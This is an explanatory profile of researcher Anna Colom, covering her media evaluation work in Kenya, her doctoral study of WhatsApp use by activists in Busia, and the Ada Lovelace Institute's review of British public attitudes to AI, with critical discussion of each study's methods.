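# Anna Colom: career and research on public participation in data and AI

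## Who is Anna Colom, and what path led to work on AI?

Anna Colom is a political and social scientist who studies how people take part in public decisions and how digital technology affects their participation. She trained as a journalist, researched broadcasting in Africa for a BBC charity, wrote a doctorate on WhatsApp and citizenship in Kenya, and then joined the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute that studies data and artificial intelligence. 4YFN's *Anna Colom*, a speaker profile for a start-up conference, lists her later post as Senior Policy Lead at The Data Tank, a non-profit in Brussels. She is also a visiting scholar at The Open University.

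Public participation, the subject that runs through these jobs, means any organised way for people outside a government or company to influence its decisions. For example, Kenya's 2010 constitution moved power from the capital to new county governments. Counties now hold public meetings about their budget plans, as Colom describes in her thesis, *Citizenship Capabilities and Instant Messaging in Western Kenya* (2023), which uses her full surname, Colom Miras. Siasa Place, the Kenyan civic organisation whose work she followed there, taught young people how the process worked so that they could not only attend but also get their priorities into policies and budgets.

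In public deliberation, members of the public learn about an issue, hear evidence, discuss it and reach recommendations. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute brought together 50 people from across the UK as a Citizens' Biometrics Council, to decide what is acceptable in the use of biometrics, the technologies that identify people by their faces, fingerprints and other bodily traits. According to the institute's *Public Participation & Research*, the council made 30 recommendations, and in 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, called its members back to comment on proposed guidance for companies.

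Public attitudes research studies what people think, and need not give them any influence. In June 2023 the same institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, published a nationally representative survey about 17 uses of AI, from facial recognition to the assessment of cancer risk. A survey like this can represent a whole population, which a group of 50 people cannot, but it mostly collects opinions that people held before anyone had explained the technology to them. The categories overlap in practice, since researchers also use deliberation to study attitudes.

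### Journalism and broadcasting

mySociety's *Anna Colom*, a profile from a British civic technology charity written while she was a doctoral student, lists a journalism degree from the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, an MSc in Development Studies from SOAS in London, research for the London School of Economics and consultancy for several NGOs. It also describes her as a documentary filmmaker and a trained facilitator of participatory video, in which people make films about their own lives and communities.

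Colom worked as a journalist in Catalonia and volunteered in international cooperation programmes. She names Arcadi Oliveres, a Catalan economist and activist who worked on the unjust distribution of the world's resources, as a particular influence. According to her thesis, she began studying Kiswahili in 2008 and started work as a researcher for international NGOs in 2010, after SOAS. She came to specialise in how media and communication affect social change and relations between states and their citizens.

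The best documented of these jobs was at BBC Media Action, the BBC's international development charity. The charity works with broadcasters, governments and other organisations on governance, health, resilience and humanitarian response, as described in its *Humanitarian broadcasting in emergencies 2015 report* (2015). It does research throughout a project, according to The Communication Initiative's *Research at BBC Media Action*. Colom designed and conducted studies across Africa to shape programmes and evaluate them. Some of the programmes aimed to change what audiences knew or did, and others to strengthen local media.

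One such evaluation looked at *Sema Kenya* ("Kenya Speaks"), a weekly television and radio debate in which ordinary Kenyans put questions to a panel of officials. In *Question*, a post for the charity's blog, Colom (2015) described how the research team tried to find out whether the show did any good. The original post, dated 2 February, gives Colom's title as Research Manager, while the later mySociety profile gives it as Senior Research Manager.

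Among people who followed the programme at least every other week, 93% thought it had improved their understanding of governance, and 94% of the regular audience agreed that it had helped to hold the government to account. But people who follow a programme that often tend to speak well of it, and many of them were probably already interested in politics. To address the second problem, the team used a nationally representative survey of Kenyans aged 15 and over to build a scale of knowledge about four of the show's themes: unemployment, security, the new constitution and the transfer of power to the counties. Regular viewers and listeners scored higher on this scale even after the analysis allowed for gender, education, purchasing power, interest in politics and membership of groups, among other things.

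Colom called this an "increase in knowledge", but the method can't establish that. A single survey can compare people who watch with people who don't, but it can't show that anyone's knowledge increased, and well-informed people may have been more likely to watch. In *Can a debate programme increase people's knowledge of democratic processes?*, which appears to summarise the same analysis, BBC Media Action acknowledged that the work "was not designed to attribute causality". The regular audience described there was 9.2% of Kenyan adults, a little over two million people.

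It was harder still to show whether knowing more leads people to do more. BBC Media Action's final evaluation, *Strengthening Accountability Through Media in Kenya* (Chitty, 2017), drew on studies with over 11,000 people and found that the show's audience took part in politics more than other people did. In interviews, though, audience members rarely traced anything they had done to something they had heard on the programme. Statistical modelling suggested that any effect on participation was indirect, working through knowledge, discussion and people's confidence that they could make a difference. Colom is not the credited author of the project's long reports. Chitty wrote the final evaluation, and Muriithi and Page wrote *What was the role of the debate programme Sema Kenya* (2014), which covered the 2013 election.

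### The doctorate

During these years Colom grew sceptical of the development sector's enthusiasm for digital technology. Colleagues often told her it was the best way to reach young people, without mentioning how many had little or no access to it. The statistics she handled as a researcher showed those gaps clearly. She also writes that she was "deeply uncomfortable" with a sector that assumed it knew what good governance was for other countries while relying mostly on literature from the English-speaking West.

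A scholarship from the UK's Economic and Social Research Council let her leave the sector and pursue these doubts in a doctorate at The Open University. By 2017 she was looking for a case to study, and her thesis is dated February 2023. According to her mySociety profile, she was studying how "digital development" might influence the citizenship identity of Kenyan women. The finished thesis has a narrower subject, the use of WhatsApp by young people and women in Busia, a Kenyan county on the Ugandan border. She found that the app's value for civic life depended heavily on who was using it. The doctorate also included a placement at Africa's Voices Foundation, but she doesn't give its dates or describe her duties.

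### The European citizens' panels

*Study on the Citizens' Panels* (Jones, Migliavacca and colleagues, 2022) lists an "Anna Colom" among its eleven authors. It was published in November 2022, three months before the date on the thesis, and evaluated part of the Conference on the Future of Europe, a year-long exercise in which EU institutions asked citizens what they wanted from the Union. The consultancy Technopolis Group did the work with two partners, Democratic Society and Henningsen Consulting, and the title page does not link any author to an employer. The topic fits Colom's later description of her background in deliberative processes, but her published biographies don't mention the study, and a shared name is not enough to credit her with it.

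Whoever this co-author was, the study is a useful record of what happens to deliberation at continental scale. The organisers contacted people at random and recruited about 800 into four panels, balanced by country, age, gender, education, employment and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. Each panel met three times between September 2021 and January 2022. Some members then went on as "ambassadors" to plenary sessions with politicians. Observers followed a random selection of the small groups, timed every speaker and took notes on how the facilitators behaved. The evaluators also ran surveys, held interviews and read the documents.

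They judged the recruitment largely successful and the facilitators uniformly good. The Conference's final proposals included every recommendation from the citizens in some form.

One criticism is that "The future of Europe" was far too broad a topic for three weekends. Participants received no briefing on what the EU does or can do, so they relied on the visiting experts, who were mostly academics and specialists in European policy. Farmers, businesses and others who live with those policies did not get to speak. Between discussions, staff sorted and merged the participants' ideas, often late at night and without the participants. They often had only automated translations to work from, and Jones and colleagues saw ideas misunderstood in the process. The organisers also did not select people by their attitude to European integration, an obvious gap in a panel about Europe. Citizens expected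 to have the central role at the plenaries, but the politicians had not expected this, and the plenary made the final decisions.

The evaluators' findings were favourable, but they finished too early to know whether any EU policy changed, and they worked under contract to the European Commission, which had helped to organise the panels.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute

The Ada Lovelace Institute dates from 2018, according to the Edinburgh Futures Institute, and its stated mission is to make data and AI work for people and society. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, appoints its board and describes the institute as "an independent research and deliberative body" in *Four new board members appointed to Ada Lovelace Institute*. The institute holds that AI can be legitimate only if the people it affects have some part in decisions about it, especially people from minoritised groups,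 who tend to face the worst harms and benefit least. It also aims to work with decision-makers who have committed to responding to the public's recommendations. That condition is sensible, because a consultation that nobody has promised to respond to can easily make a decision look as if the public consented to it.

Colom was the institute's Public Participation and Research Lead. 4YFN describes the job as making sure that public perspectives and experiences enter policy, research and decision-making. Lloyd's Register Foundation's profile of an earlier holder of the title, *Aidan Peppin, Public Participation & Research Lead, Ada Lovelace Institute*, gives more concrete examples. Peppin led work on the Citizens' Biometrics Council, reviewed the literature on public attitudes to data and ran the national survey with the Alan Turing Institute. These were Peppin's projects, not Colom's, but they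 show that the lead organises deliberations, runs surveys and reviews other people's research.

None of the biographies gives dates for Colom's time there. Peppin still had the title while preparing the survey published in June 2023. Colom held the post during the institute's rapid review of evidence on public attitudes to AI, published around the time of that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain, and had left by October 2024. Tech Policy Press' *Anna Colom* confirms the post but not the dates. None of the profiles from Tech Policy Press, 4YFN and mySociety mentions a post at Involve, the UK public participation charity.

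It is difficult to judge how much the Ada Lovelace Institute's work changes from its own account. The institute reports that it presented the 2023 survey to a parliamentary group on AI, and that evidence from the biometrics council helped to "inform and influence" a British data protection bill and the EU's AI Act. It does not identify a provision in either that would have been different without that evidence. Access to lawmakers is valuable, but it falls well short of the "systematic involvement of public voices" that the institute is working towards.

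### The Data Tank

Colom had moved to The Data Tank by mid-October 2024, when she recorded *Anna Colom*, an episode of the programming podcast defn. (The date is inferred from a remark that the Nobel Prize in Chemistry had been awarded the week before.) The hosts had heard her give a keynote at a programmers' conference in Belgium a few weeks earlier. She says she has no technical background, and the organisers had wanted a critical view from outside the field. In the interview she also mentioned serving on a task force at Partnership on AI, an American non-profit, which drew up guidelines to help people in private companies build public participation into the design of their technology.

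The Data Tank works on the reuse of data, which means putting information that an organisation already holds to a public purpose, such as planning how people move around a city or protecting biodiversity. Much of its work is about data stewards, the people inside organisations who find out who holds useful data and who needs it, then arrange for them to work together. Stewards also have to ask where the data came from, how it was gathered, and whether the people concerned have given what Colom calls a social licence, a form of collective consent that they might express through public participation. AI has made those questions more pressing because developers have gathered vast amounts of material without settling them. Colom told defn that the organisation was very new and still developing its thinking on this.

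Her complaint about online data had changed little since her years in development research. She told the hosts that some governments scrape social media and then say they know what the public wants, which she called "just the opposite of public participation".

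## What did the research in Kenya find about WhatsApp and citizenship?

For her doctorate, Colom studied three WhatsApp groups in Busia County where young activists planned how to deal with their local government. She wanted to know whether the app helped them to act as citizens, and whom it left out. Governments can't scrape WhatsApp groups as easily as public posts, because WhatsApp encrypts the messages and outsiders need someone to let them in.

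Colom Miras found little evidence in the research literature that technology for citizens made officials more accountable, least of all to women and other disadvantaged groups, although governments and charities had invested in it expecting that result. One large programme, Making All Voices Count, made 178 grants in several countries, including Kenya. The programme concluded in its own review that technology could help people to mobilise but could rarely, on its own, support the trust and deliberation that citizens and governments need.

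Most research on online politics had looked at Twitter and Facebook, where posts are easy to study, but 97% of Kenya's internet users were on WhatsApp every month. Only a minority of Kenyans used the internet, however. In the 2019 census, 45.3% of urban men had been online in the previous three months, compared with 11.3% of rural women.

### Capabilities, conversion factors and affordances

Colom needed a definition of citizenship to judge whether an app helps people to be citizens. She used the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen developed as an alternative to measuring development by income. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, and a functioning is what a person actually does or is. For example, taking part in a protest is a functioning, and someone who is free to take part but prefers to stay at home still has the capability.

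A woman with a phone and some data has the resources to sign an online petition, but she may lack the capability if she doesn't know how, her husband inspects her phone, or her village has no signal. These conditions are called conversion factors, and the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns sorts them into personal ones such as skill, social ones such as norms about women, and environmental ones such as infrastructure.

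Colom used the concept of affordances to study WhatsApp itself. Affordances are the possibilities for action that a technology offers a particular user in a particular setting. WhatsApp lets users send a county budget to a whole group at once, but whether anyone reads it, or dares to ask about it, depends on the people and their circumstances. The concept lets a researcher consider an app's features without assuming that they have the same effect everywhere.

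Intersectionality, a term the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined in 1989, is the analysis of how several inequalities combine in one person's situation. Crenshaw discussed a case in which five Black women accused General Motors of discrimination. The court found no grounds for their claim because the company hired both women and Black people, even though the women were white and the Black employees were men. Similarly, a study of "young people" in Busia could miss what happens to a poor young woman in a village.

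Colom combined these ideas in a framework where WhatsApp's affordances may improve the conditions that let people turn resources into capabilities, and capabilities into action. She asked for whom each step was true. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has proposed a universal list of capabilities, while Robeyns argues that lists should depend on their purpose and setting. Colom followed Robeyns and drew her list from what participants said and did. This avoids importing a foreign idea of good citizenship, which was one of her worries about the development sector. But people who have had little often learn to expect less and limit what they want. Colom acknowledges this problem, which economists and philosophers call adaptive preferences, though a list drawn from people's own accounts can't fully avoid it.

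### Eight months in Busia

Busia had almost 894,000 people in 2019, 87% of them in rural areas. Among those aged 15 and over, 61% owned a mobile phone but only 21% had used the internet in the previous three months. Siasa Place, a youth-led organisation founded in 2015, was starting to train a core group of young activists there, who would then train others. The organisation stated in its strategic plan that most young people were on social media, the kind of assumption Colom had set out to question.

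She recorded interviews with 25 people, 17 women and 8 men, from all seven constituencies in the county. Most were between 20 and 35, and three worked for Siasa Place. Because she included men, she could see men and women in the same group disagree. She also attended training days, women's savings groups and public budget meetings, and kept a diary of her own part in events.

She observed the three WhatsApp groups for eight months and exported the conversations every two weeks. She also ran a focus group on WhatsApp with five women and five men. It lasted a day, with questions spaced out so that participants could answer between other tasks. The women seemed to her more willing to contribute than in some of the face-to-face meetings. In a 2021 article in *Qualitative Research*, she concluded that the format had given participants a comfortable space to reflect and deliberate.

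Colom analysed the material as discourse, examining both what people said and what they were doing by saying it, such as claiming a right or answering an insult. Before leaving Busia, she showed a group of the activists her first themes and asked what they disagreed with and what was missing.

To get consent to observe private groups, Colom first approached each group's administrator, then posted a message in Kiswahili asking all the members for permission and telling them that she would export and analyse what they wrote. She stayed almost entirely silent afterwards, and when the observation ended she asked to remain as a peer so she could share her results. This approach was careful, but a message to a busy group can't establish that every member has read it and agreed. For the focus group, she got each person's consent privately, paid for their mobile data, and warned them that others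 could forward or screenshot what they wrote.

Some participants feared retaliation for their activism, so Colom removed names and phone numbers. She named the county and the organisation Siasa Place, which wanted to be named. The research would be hard to understand without these details, but they make it easier for people who know the activists to guess who is speaking.

### What participants valued

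Colom identified nine capabilities. Five relate to citizenship, as might be expected: information, fair access to services, a say in decisions, the exercise of democratic rights and the chance to improve other people's lives. The other four concern a person's standing among others. She called them mattering, voice and belonging; aspiration and purpose; respect and integrity; and affiliation and social interaction.

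Mattering is the sense that who you are and what you do counts to other people. One participant said older people at meetings treated the young as a disturbance. Activists found respect especially hard to get, because *siasa*, the Swahili word for politics, has such bad associations that one trainer advised them not to use it. For many women, affiliation meant savings groups, where members pooled money for household goods or small businesses and talked about trouble at home, including violence.

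These less expected capabilities help explain why a legal right to attend a meeting may change little, since people who expect to be ignored have good reason to stay away. According to Colom Miras, information about rights helped "activate" citizenship, but so did having a place to belong and discuss things, and believing that change was possible. Activists often reminded one another that women and young people were the majority of the population.

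Acting in public could make it easier for others to act. At one budget meeting, a participant complained that it had started late and asked the officials to apologise. When one of them asked who he was, he replied, "I am a Kenyan citizen," and questioned particular lines of the budget. The facilitator apologised for the delay and explained that people who wanted more time could write a memorandum. At the same meeting, a woman asked why there was no money to pay community health workers. Four months later, she told Colom that her question had led a local chief to involve an NGO and get the workers paid. This is the most tangible result in the study, although it rests on her account.

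WhatsApp gave people a place to practise citing the constitution before they did so in front of officials. In February 2019, an activist posted a photograph of a petition demanding a public meeting about student bursaries. Others congratulated the sender by citing the articles of the constitution that the petition put into effect, including Article 1, which places sovereignty in the people. The next month, a participant at a public forum cited Article 1 to the officials, and the facilitator replied, "We are aware of article one my friend."

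Colom argues that small, private groups let people build and perform citizenship among themselves before they do it in public. Members could try out an argument, show what they had done and receive encouragement, and they felt less likely to be dismissed than in a public meeting. Her list of affordances therefore includes perceived privacy, perceived freedom and looser hierarchies, as well as speed and wide reach. The privacy and freedom had limits, however. During one training day, the activists watched a news clip in which officials warned WhatsApp group administrators that they were responsible for controlling and reporting hate speech and "fake news".

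The argument is plausible, but the activists also practised outside WhatsApp, during training, when they invented a radio show and interviewed one another for it. They moved from private chat to public forum, which fits Colom's account but does not show that the chat made the difference.

### From "not worthy" to training others

Colom arranged her material by theme, so no participant's story appears in one place. But the remarks of one woman, identified only as P19, cover every step in the chain.

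P19 came from what she called a humble background and had thought of politics as a vice and as something for the rich. She knew that she had rights but used to ignore them. When she felt she ought to speak to leaders, she held back because she was afraid and felt "not worthy". The constitution already gave her the right to take part, but her lack of confidence and what she had learned about who politics was for made it hard for her to do so.

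The civic education programme gave her information and a role in mobilising other young people. She called it a new beginning and said she was less shy. WhatsApp made the work easier. Someone could send the county budget to the others so they didn't have to travel to collect it, and notices of meetings reached people who would otherwise have missed them. Everyone in a group could write at once, without needing credit to answer each text message, and she described the group as a free space.

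She then trained other young people in her community, and she thought they came to feel worth consulting, which is the functioning at the end of the chain. After almost a year, she said that young people who had once been afraid of local leaders could now talk to them.

P19 credits the training with changing how she saw politics, and WhatsApp mainly with speed and convenience. The app probably helped her do more, but little in her account suggests that it could have replaced the training. She also couldn't rely on it, because she could go a month without being online when she had no money for data and no free Wi-Fi.

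### Losing the phone, losing the group

Another activist, P17, used WhatsApp to call her youth group to public meetings and phoned members who didn't have it. She spent 600 shillings (about £4) a week on data. After her smartphone broke, she could no longer follow what activists in other parts of the county were doing, and she missed their casual invitations to join them on visits. She tried a cybercafé, but the connection was too slow.

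In *What does citizenship mean for young people in Busia*, the first of her two articles for Siasa Place's website, Colom quotes a woman who had less standing than a man doing the same work. The woman said people shouted at her when she tried to run training sessions, which they would not do to a man.

One participant, P18, had no WhatsApp for part of the study. To send a facilitator her report on an activity, she had to find her husband, buy data and send the pictures from his phone. At one training session, a facilitator challenged several participants over late reports, and it turned out that they had no WhatsApp or laptop. One had found a cybercafé, but it cost 400 shillings to use. When a group does its business on an app, people with poor access miss information and can also start to look unreliable, which is a major problem for activists who wanted above all to be taken seriously.

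Such gaps were common. In one participant's youth group, only six of the 23 members could use WhatsApp. The reasons overlapped, since a woman in a village was more likely to lack money, a signal and control over her time. Better access would not have removed every barrier. One woman told Colom that her growing public role had brought her both recognition and violence from her husband.

The activists knew about the gaps and worked around them with calls, text messages, radio, church gatherings and *barazas*, the village meetings that local chiefs hold. In one chat, a member reminded the chair to text those who had "gone analog". In the second Siasa Place article, *How can civic engagement better support young people*, Colom concludes that messaging in small groups was very helpful, but that organisations can exclude people further if they ignore these inequalities.

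Colom had taken up the same concern at the start of the pandemic, when more people were talking about the digital divide. In her post *COVID-19 and what the digital divide means for people's livelihoods in Kenya*, she discussed what unequal access meant for people's lives. She sent it to her participants over WhatsApp.

### How far the findings reach

Every participant came to Colom directly or indirectly through Siasa Place, which was teaching many of them about rights, information and the constitution while she was asking what they valued. Colom accepts that the teaching shaped their answers. The list of nine capabilities therefore partly reflects what civic education had persuaded participants to care about.

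Some trainers expected young people to name jobs as their most urgent problem, but the activists chose water. A member of Siasa Place saw a class difference, with educated young people asking for jobs and less educated ones asking for water.

The study's causal claims are weaker than its descriptions. Colom had no comparable group of activists working without WhatsApp, so she couldn't separate the app's effect from that of the training, the meetings or the friendships. Her categories also make the causal chain hard to test, because information and collective organising appear both as things people value and as means to other things they value. This overlap is realistic, and Robeyns sees nothing wrong with it in principle.

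Colom suggests that few participants spoke about disability because disabled people were underrepresented in the places where she worked. Her own presence also affected what she heard. One woman asked whether she knew any missionaries who might fund local groups, and Colom took this as a sign of how participants might see a white European.

Colom treats all knowledge as partial and dependent on where the observer stands, and she does not present her list as exhaustive or as representative of young people in Busia. She offers it as "a point of departure" for people who design civic programmes, and the study succeeds on those terms. An organisation that plans to consult people over WhatsApp can learn from it to ask who owns the phone, who pays for the data and who will feel able to speak. The organisation would still need a survey to find out how many people it would miss.

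## What did the Ada Lovelace Institute review find that people think about AI?

After her close study of activists in Busia, Colom worked largely with national surveys of thousands of people when she was at the Ada Lovelace Institute. She and her colleagues Octavia Field Reid and Roshni Modhvadia reviewed 30 studies of public opinion for policymakers. They published the review, *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023), on 26 October 2023, shortly before the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety.

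The review found that people judge AI by what it is used for. Most people welcome it in science and in the early diagnosis of disease, but many worry when it helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment. People also want independent regulation, explanations of decisions and a way to appeal against them.

In *The Public and AI*, a podcast from the Scottish AI Alliance, Colom said that the public and civil society had been largely missing from the discussions before the summit. She and her colleagues had little time, so they gathered existing evidence.

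### How the review was made

The three researchers searched online by keyword, added the institute's own research and considered recent studies received through professional contacts. They assessed each study's quality and relevance, then sorted the results by theme. The oldest evidence dates from 2014, and the vast majority from 2018 or later. They call this a rapid review, which means they don't claim it is exhaustive. They did not publish their search terms, their quality criteria or a list of the studies they rejected, so others can't repeat the selection or check whether it left out awkward results.

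The 30 studies were 14 representative surveys, nine deliberative processes, six sets of interviews or focus groups, and one piece of peer research, in which people with direct experience of a problem help to design and carry out the study. Some, including a poll on vaccine passports, are about data rather than AI. Field Reid and colleagues included them because AI systems depend on collecting data. That is reasonable for a question about privacy, but opinions on vaccine passports are little guide to what people think about, for example, robots that care for the elderly.

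The review's most important source is the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), a survey of 4,010 adults in Great Britain in November and December 2022. More than 20 of the review's 185 footnotes cite it. The survey was Peppin's project, but the acknowledgements list Colom, Field Reid and Modhvadia among eight co-authors. The review's three authors were therefore summarising a survey that they had helped to write.

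The institute also published a blog post, "Meaningful public participation and AI", on similar topics to the review. We Count's entry in a Canadian catalogue, *Meaningful Public Participation and AI*, describes the post as the first in a series on participation in policymaking around the world. Neither that entry nor a second one, by James (2024), names the post's author, so it is unclear whether Colom wrote it.

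### What people welcome and what worries them

In the 2022 survey, most people thought 11 of the 17 uses of AI were somewhat or very beneficial. The most popular was software that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from a scan, which 88% considered beneficial. The uses that concerned the most people were driverless cars (72%) and autonomous weapons (71%).

People often saw benefits and dangers in the same technology. Of those asked about the cancer software, 56% feared that doctors would rely on it too heavily, so at least 44% must have both had this fear and thought the software beneficial. Other researchers also found mixed views. When the Office for National Statistics asked people in the UK whether AI would affect society well or badly, the most common answer was in the middle. A poll that asks only whether people are for or against AI would miss most of these mixed views.

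Support was weaker where AI might replace human contact. Virtual healthcare assistants concerned 55% of people and robotic care assistants 48%. Asked about specific drawbacks of robotic carers, 78% thought patients would miss out on human interaction. Field Reid and colleagues also report that 68% of people in the British survey were concerned that targeted advertising on social media would gather personal information that companies could share, and that nearly two fifths of American workers in a 2023 American Psychological Association survey worried that AI might make some or all of their duties obsolete.

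People also cared about who builds the technology. For software that assesses welfare claims, 66% would be concerned if a private company made it, compared with 42% if a university did. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, found that 43% of people trusted big technology companies to handle data safely and accountably, and only 30% trusted social media companies.

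The review also challenges the idea that people worry about AI because they don't understand it. In the British survey, graduates and people who felt well informed about technology were less likely to think that the benefits of facial recognition outweighed their concerns. Colom repeated this point on the podcast and warned against dismissing public worries as ignorance.

The warning is fair, but the review omits that, in the same survey, people who had already heard of AI for predicting cancer, or of robotic care assistants, tended to view them more favourably than people who had not. *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of opinion research by the AI policy research group GovAI, is more balanced, reporting that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic but can also be more worried about particular risks.

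### Rules, explanations and a say

The survey asked people which of a list of measures would make them more comfortable with AI. The most common choice was laws and regulations (62%), followed by clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision (59%) and keeping personal information secure (56%). People could choose as many measures as they liked, and the question did not mention any downsides, such as slower services, so the figures show wide approval of regulation but not how much people would give up for it. When asked to name up to two bodies that should be most responsible for safety, 41% chose an independent regulator, the most common answer.

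The deliberations show more clearly what sort of regulation people want. The Citizens' Biometrics Council wanted a single independent body to bring order to a crowded field, with penalties proportionate to the offence. Members of the institute's citizens' juries on data in pandemics wanted members of the public to sit on any regulator.

The evidence on explanations is less consistent than the review suggests. Only 10% of people in the survey thought an accurate decision mattered more than an explained one. Field Reid and colleagues cite this survey and five other references for the claim that people want to understand decisions even if that makes the decisions somewhat less accurate. But one of those references, a 2022 paper by Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues, is titled "Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in artificial intelligence". Field Reid and colleagues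 add that people's preferences depend on the stakes and on whether an explanation would help them act.

The review's finding that people want a meaningful say in decisions about AI rests mainly on deliberations and interviews. People who agree to spend days discussing policy are probably keener on public involvement than those who decline. The second wave of the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), provides a partial check. Half of the public did not feel that decisions about AI represented their views and values, while 27% did. But that doesn't mean they want citizens to do the overseeing. When asked who should be responsible for safety, only 30% of people in England chose an oversight committee with citizen involvement, while 58% across the UK chose an independent regulator.

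### AI in hiring, studied four ways

In the 2022 survey, about 2,000 people answered questions about AI recruitment software that reads job applications and decides who is eligible. Of these, 64% feared that employers would rely on it too much instead of using their own judgement, and 61% thought it would be worse than a recruiter at taking account of individual circumstances. However, 41% expected it to discriminate less than recruiters do, and only 19% expected it to discriminate more.

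The survey shows how common each opinion was, and that people who distrust hiring software don't necessarily think it is biased. But only 35% had heard of the technology before, so most were reacting to a short description. In it, respondents read that many employers who use such software look only at the applications it approves, which may have prompted the fear of overreliance. The survey also doesn't show whether people would still expect less discrimination after learning, for example, that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool that was biased against women.

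Workshops and interviews are better than surveys at finding out people's reasons. The review cites workshops that Allison Woodruff and colleagues ran in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. One Finnish participant did not believe that AI could "know whether I'm suitable for some job or not". A few people feared that institutions would share a mistaken decision, leaving the applicant no way to escape it. Participants valued explanations partly because these could help an applicant expose discrimination and argue back. These reasons help explain the survey's figures, but a few workshops can't show how many people share them.

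The Citizens' Biometrics Council gives some idea of what a public deliberation on hiring software could add, though the review doesn't describe one on that subject. One member, a young Black man, asked whether the stigma he already faced would become part of the technology. The council made six recommendations on bias, discrimination and accuracy, including that developers should make sure systems are accurate before anyone uses them.

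A similar group on hiring could question recruiters, software companies and rejected applicants, then decide whether the law should require a person to read every application. But its members would by then know far more about it than most people, so their views would no longer be typical. The outcome would also depend heavily on which witnesses the organisers chose, as it did at the European citizens' panels.

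Peer research could change the research question. The review's only example is the institute's study of digital health services, in which participants complained that nobody had consulted them about new services or even told them about the changes. Jobseekers who helped to design a study of hiring might decide that the software matters less than other barriers, such as an application form they can't complete on a phone. Colom found barriers of this kind in Busia. Researchers who start with a list of AI technologies are likely to miss them, although a peer study is usually too small to show how common they are.

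Field Reid and colleagues classify surveys, interviews and focus groups as consultation, because participants have little power over what happens next. They think deliberation and jointly designed research can give people more influence, but only if decision-makers act on the results.

### How strong the evidence is

The review states that its search was not exhaustive and that most of what it found came from the UK and other English-speaking countries. The "public" in its title is mainly the British public. Colom had objected to the same imbalance in the development sector. The imbalance affects the results, since GovAI reports that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in Britain or the United States.

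Field Reid and colleagues also acknowledge that the 2022 survey could not represent minority groups well. It included 261 Asian and 90 Black respondents. Each person answered questions about only nine of the 17 technologies, so roughly 45 Black people would have been asked about AI in hiring. That is far too few for a reliable estimate, even though discrimination is one of the main concerns about this use of AI.

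The authors say there was little evidence on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Their section on these models relies on one set of focus groups by the CDEI. Participants were comfortable with the models summarising large amounts of data, but less comfortable with them handling emotional conversations or making decisions. One participant who worked in education doubted that a model would save time marking homework if a teacher then had to check the marking. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after fieldwork for the 2022 survey began, so the survey mostly records what people thought before they had heard of it.

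The review openly uses the institute's own research but doesn't discuss this as a weakness. The institute produced the survey, the peer research and several of the deliberations. The review presents the consistency of its evidence as a strength, but some of that consistency comes from using the same results more than once. For example, it cites the 64% figure on recruitment to support separate points about overreliance on technology and people's control over decisions.

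The Ada Lovelace Institute also has a position of its own, and reports that the review helped strengthen its case for regulation. Later research gives a reason for caution about the findings, though the institute's position doesn't make them wrong. In *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions*, Oman describes an evidence review that she and Sara Cannizzaro carried out for Public Voices in AI, a project that ran from 2024 to 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute was a partner in the project, but the project's team list does not include Colom.

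Oman and Cannizzaro examined 320 pieces of evidence, recording who had done the research, why, how and with whom. They found that researchers who were positive about AI tended to report that the public was positive too, while critics tended to report that the public was worried. This may be because critics, for example, word their questions differently or ask about more troubling uses.

They also found a lot of what Oman calls "inclusion washing", where researchers target a group to give an impression of acceptance. In one case, researchers reported that Black women supported AI in breast cancer diagnosis, but they had spoken only to Black women and worded the questions in a way that made that conclusion easy to reach. The 2022 survey avoided this, since it left out differences between ethnic groups that its sample was too small to support.

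Some of the review's main findings also appear in work by organisations with different aims. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI*, which is about building trust so that people adopt AI faster, also describes a public that sees both risk and opportunity. A March 2023 poll by the research company Public First found that 62% of UK adults supported a new government agency to regulate new AI models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's outlook alone is therefore unlikely to have produced these results.

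### What later surveys found

The figures in the 2023 review are now mainly of historical interest. For the second wave of the survey, researchers asked 3,513 people across the UK in October and November 2024 about eight uses of AI, six of which had been in the first survey.

| Measure | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| More comfortable with laws and regulations | 62% | 72% |
| More comfortable with procedures for appeal | 59% | 65% |
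| See AI for cancer risk as beneficial | 88% | 86% |
| See facial recognition in policing as beneficial | 86% | 91% |
| Concerned about AI for assessing welfare claims | 44% | 59% |

Demand for regulation persisted and probably grew. People's views of the benefits changed little, but concern rose for all six uses of AI covered in both waves. The researchers warn that these comparisons are not conclusive, because the second wave surveyed different people, drawn from a different panel, and added Northern Ireland. The CDEI's separate tracking survey provides some support for the rise in concern. Sylvie Hobden, the CDEI's head of public attitudes, said on the podcast that the 2023 results showed a growing share of people expecting AI to have a negative effect on society overall.

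The second wave also filled part of the gap on minority groups, with 433 Asian and 198 Black respondents. It found that 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39% of the public. The national figures from 2022 did not show this difference. The researchers missed their target of 380 Black respondents because the panel had only 353 Black members and not all of them replied.

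It also produced much more evidence on chatbots and other large language models. By late 2024, 61% of people had heard of these systems and 40% had used them. Most people (63%) thought they were beneficial, but 66% worried that they would weaken problem-solving and critical thinking.

Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial intelligence* that political orientation shapes how people see AI. But NatCen, the social research centre that published their work, reports that about seven in ten people would feel more comfortable if laws governed AI, with similar support across the political spectrum.

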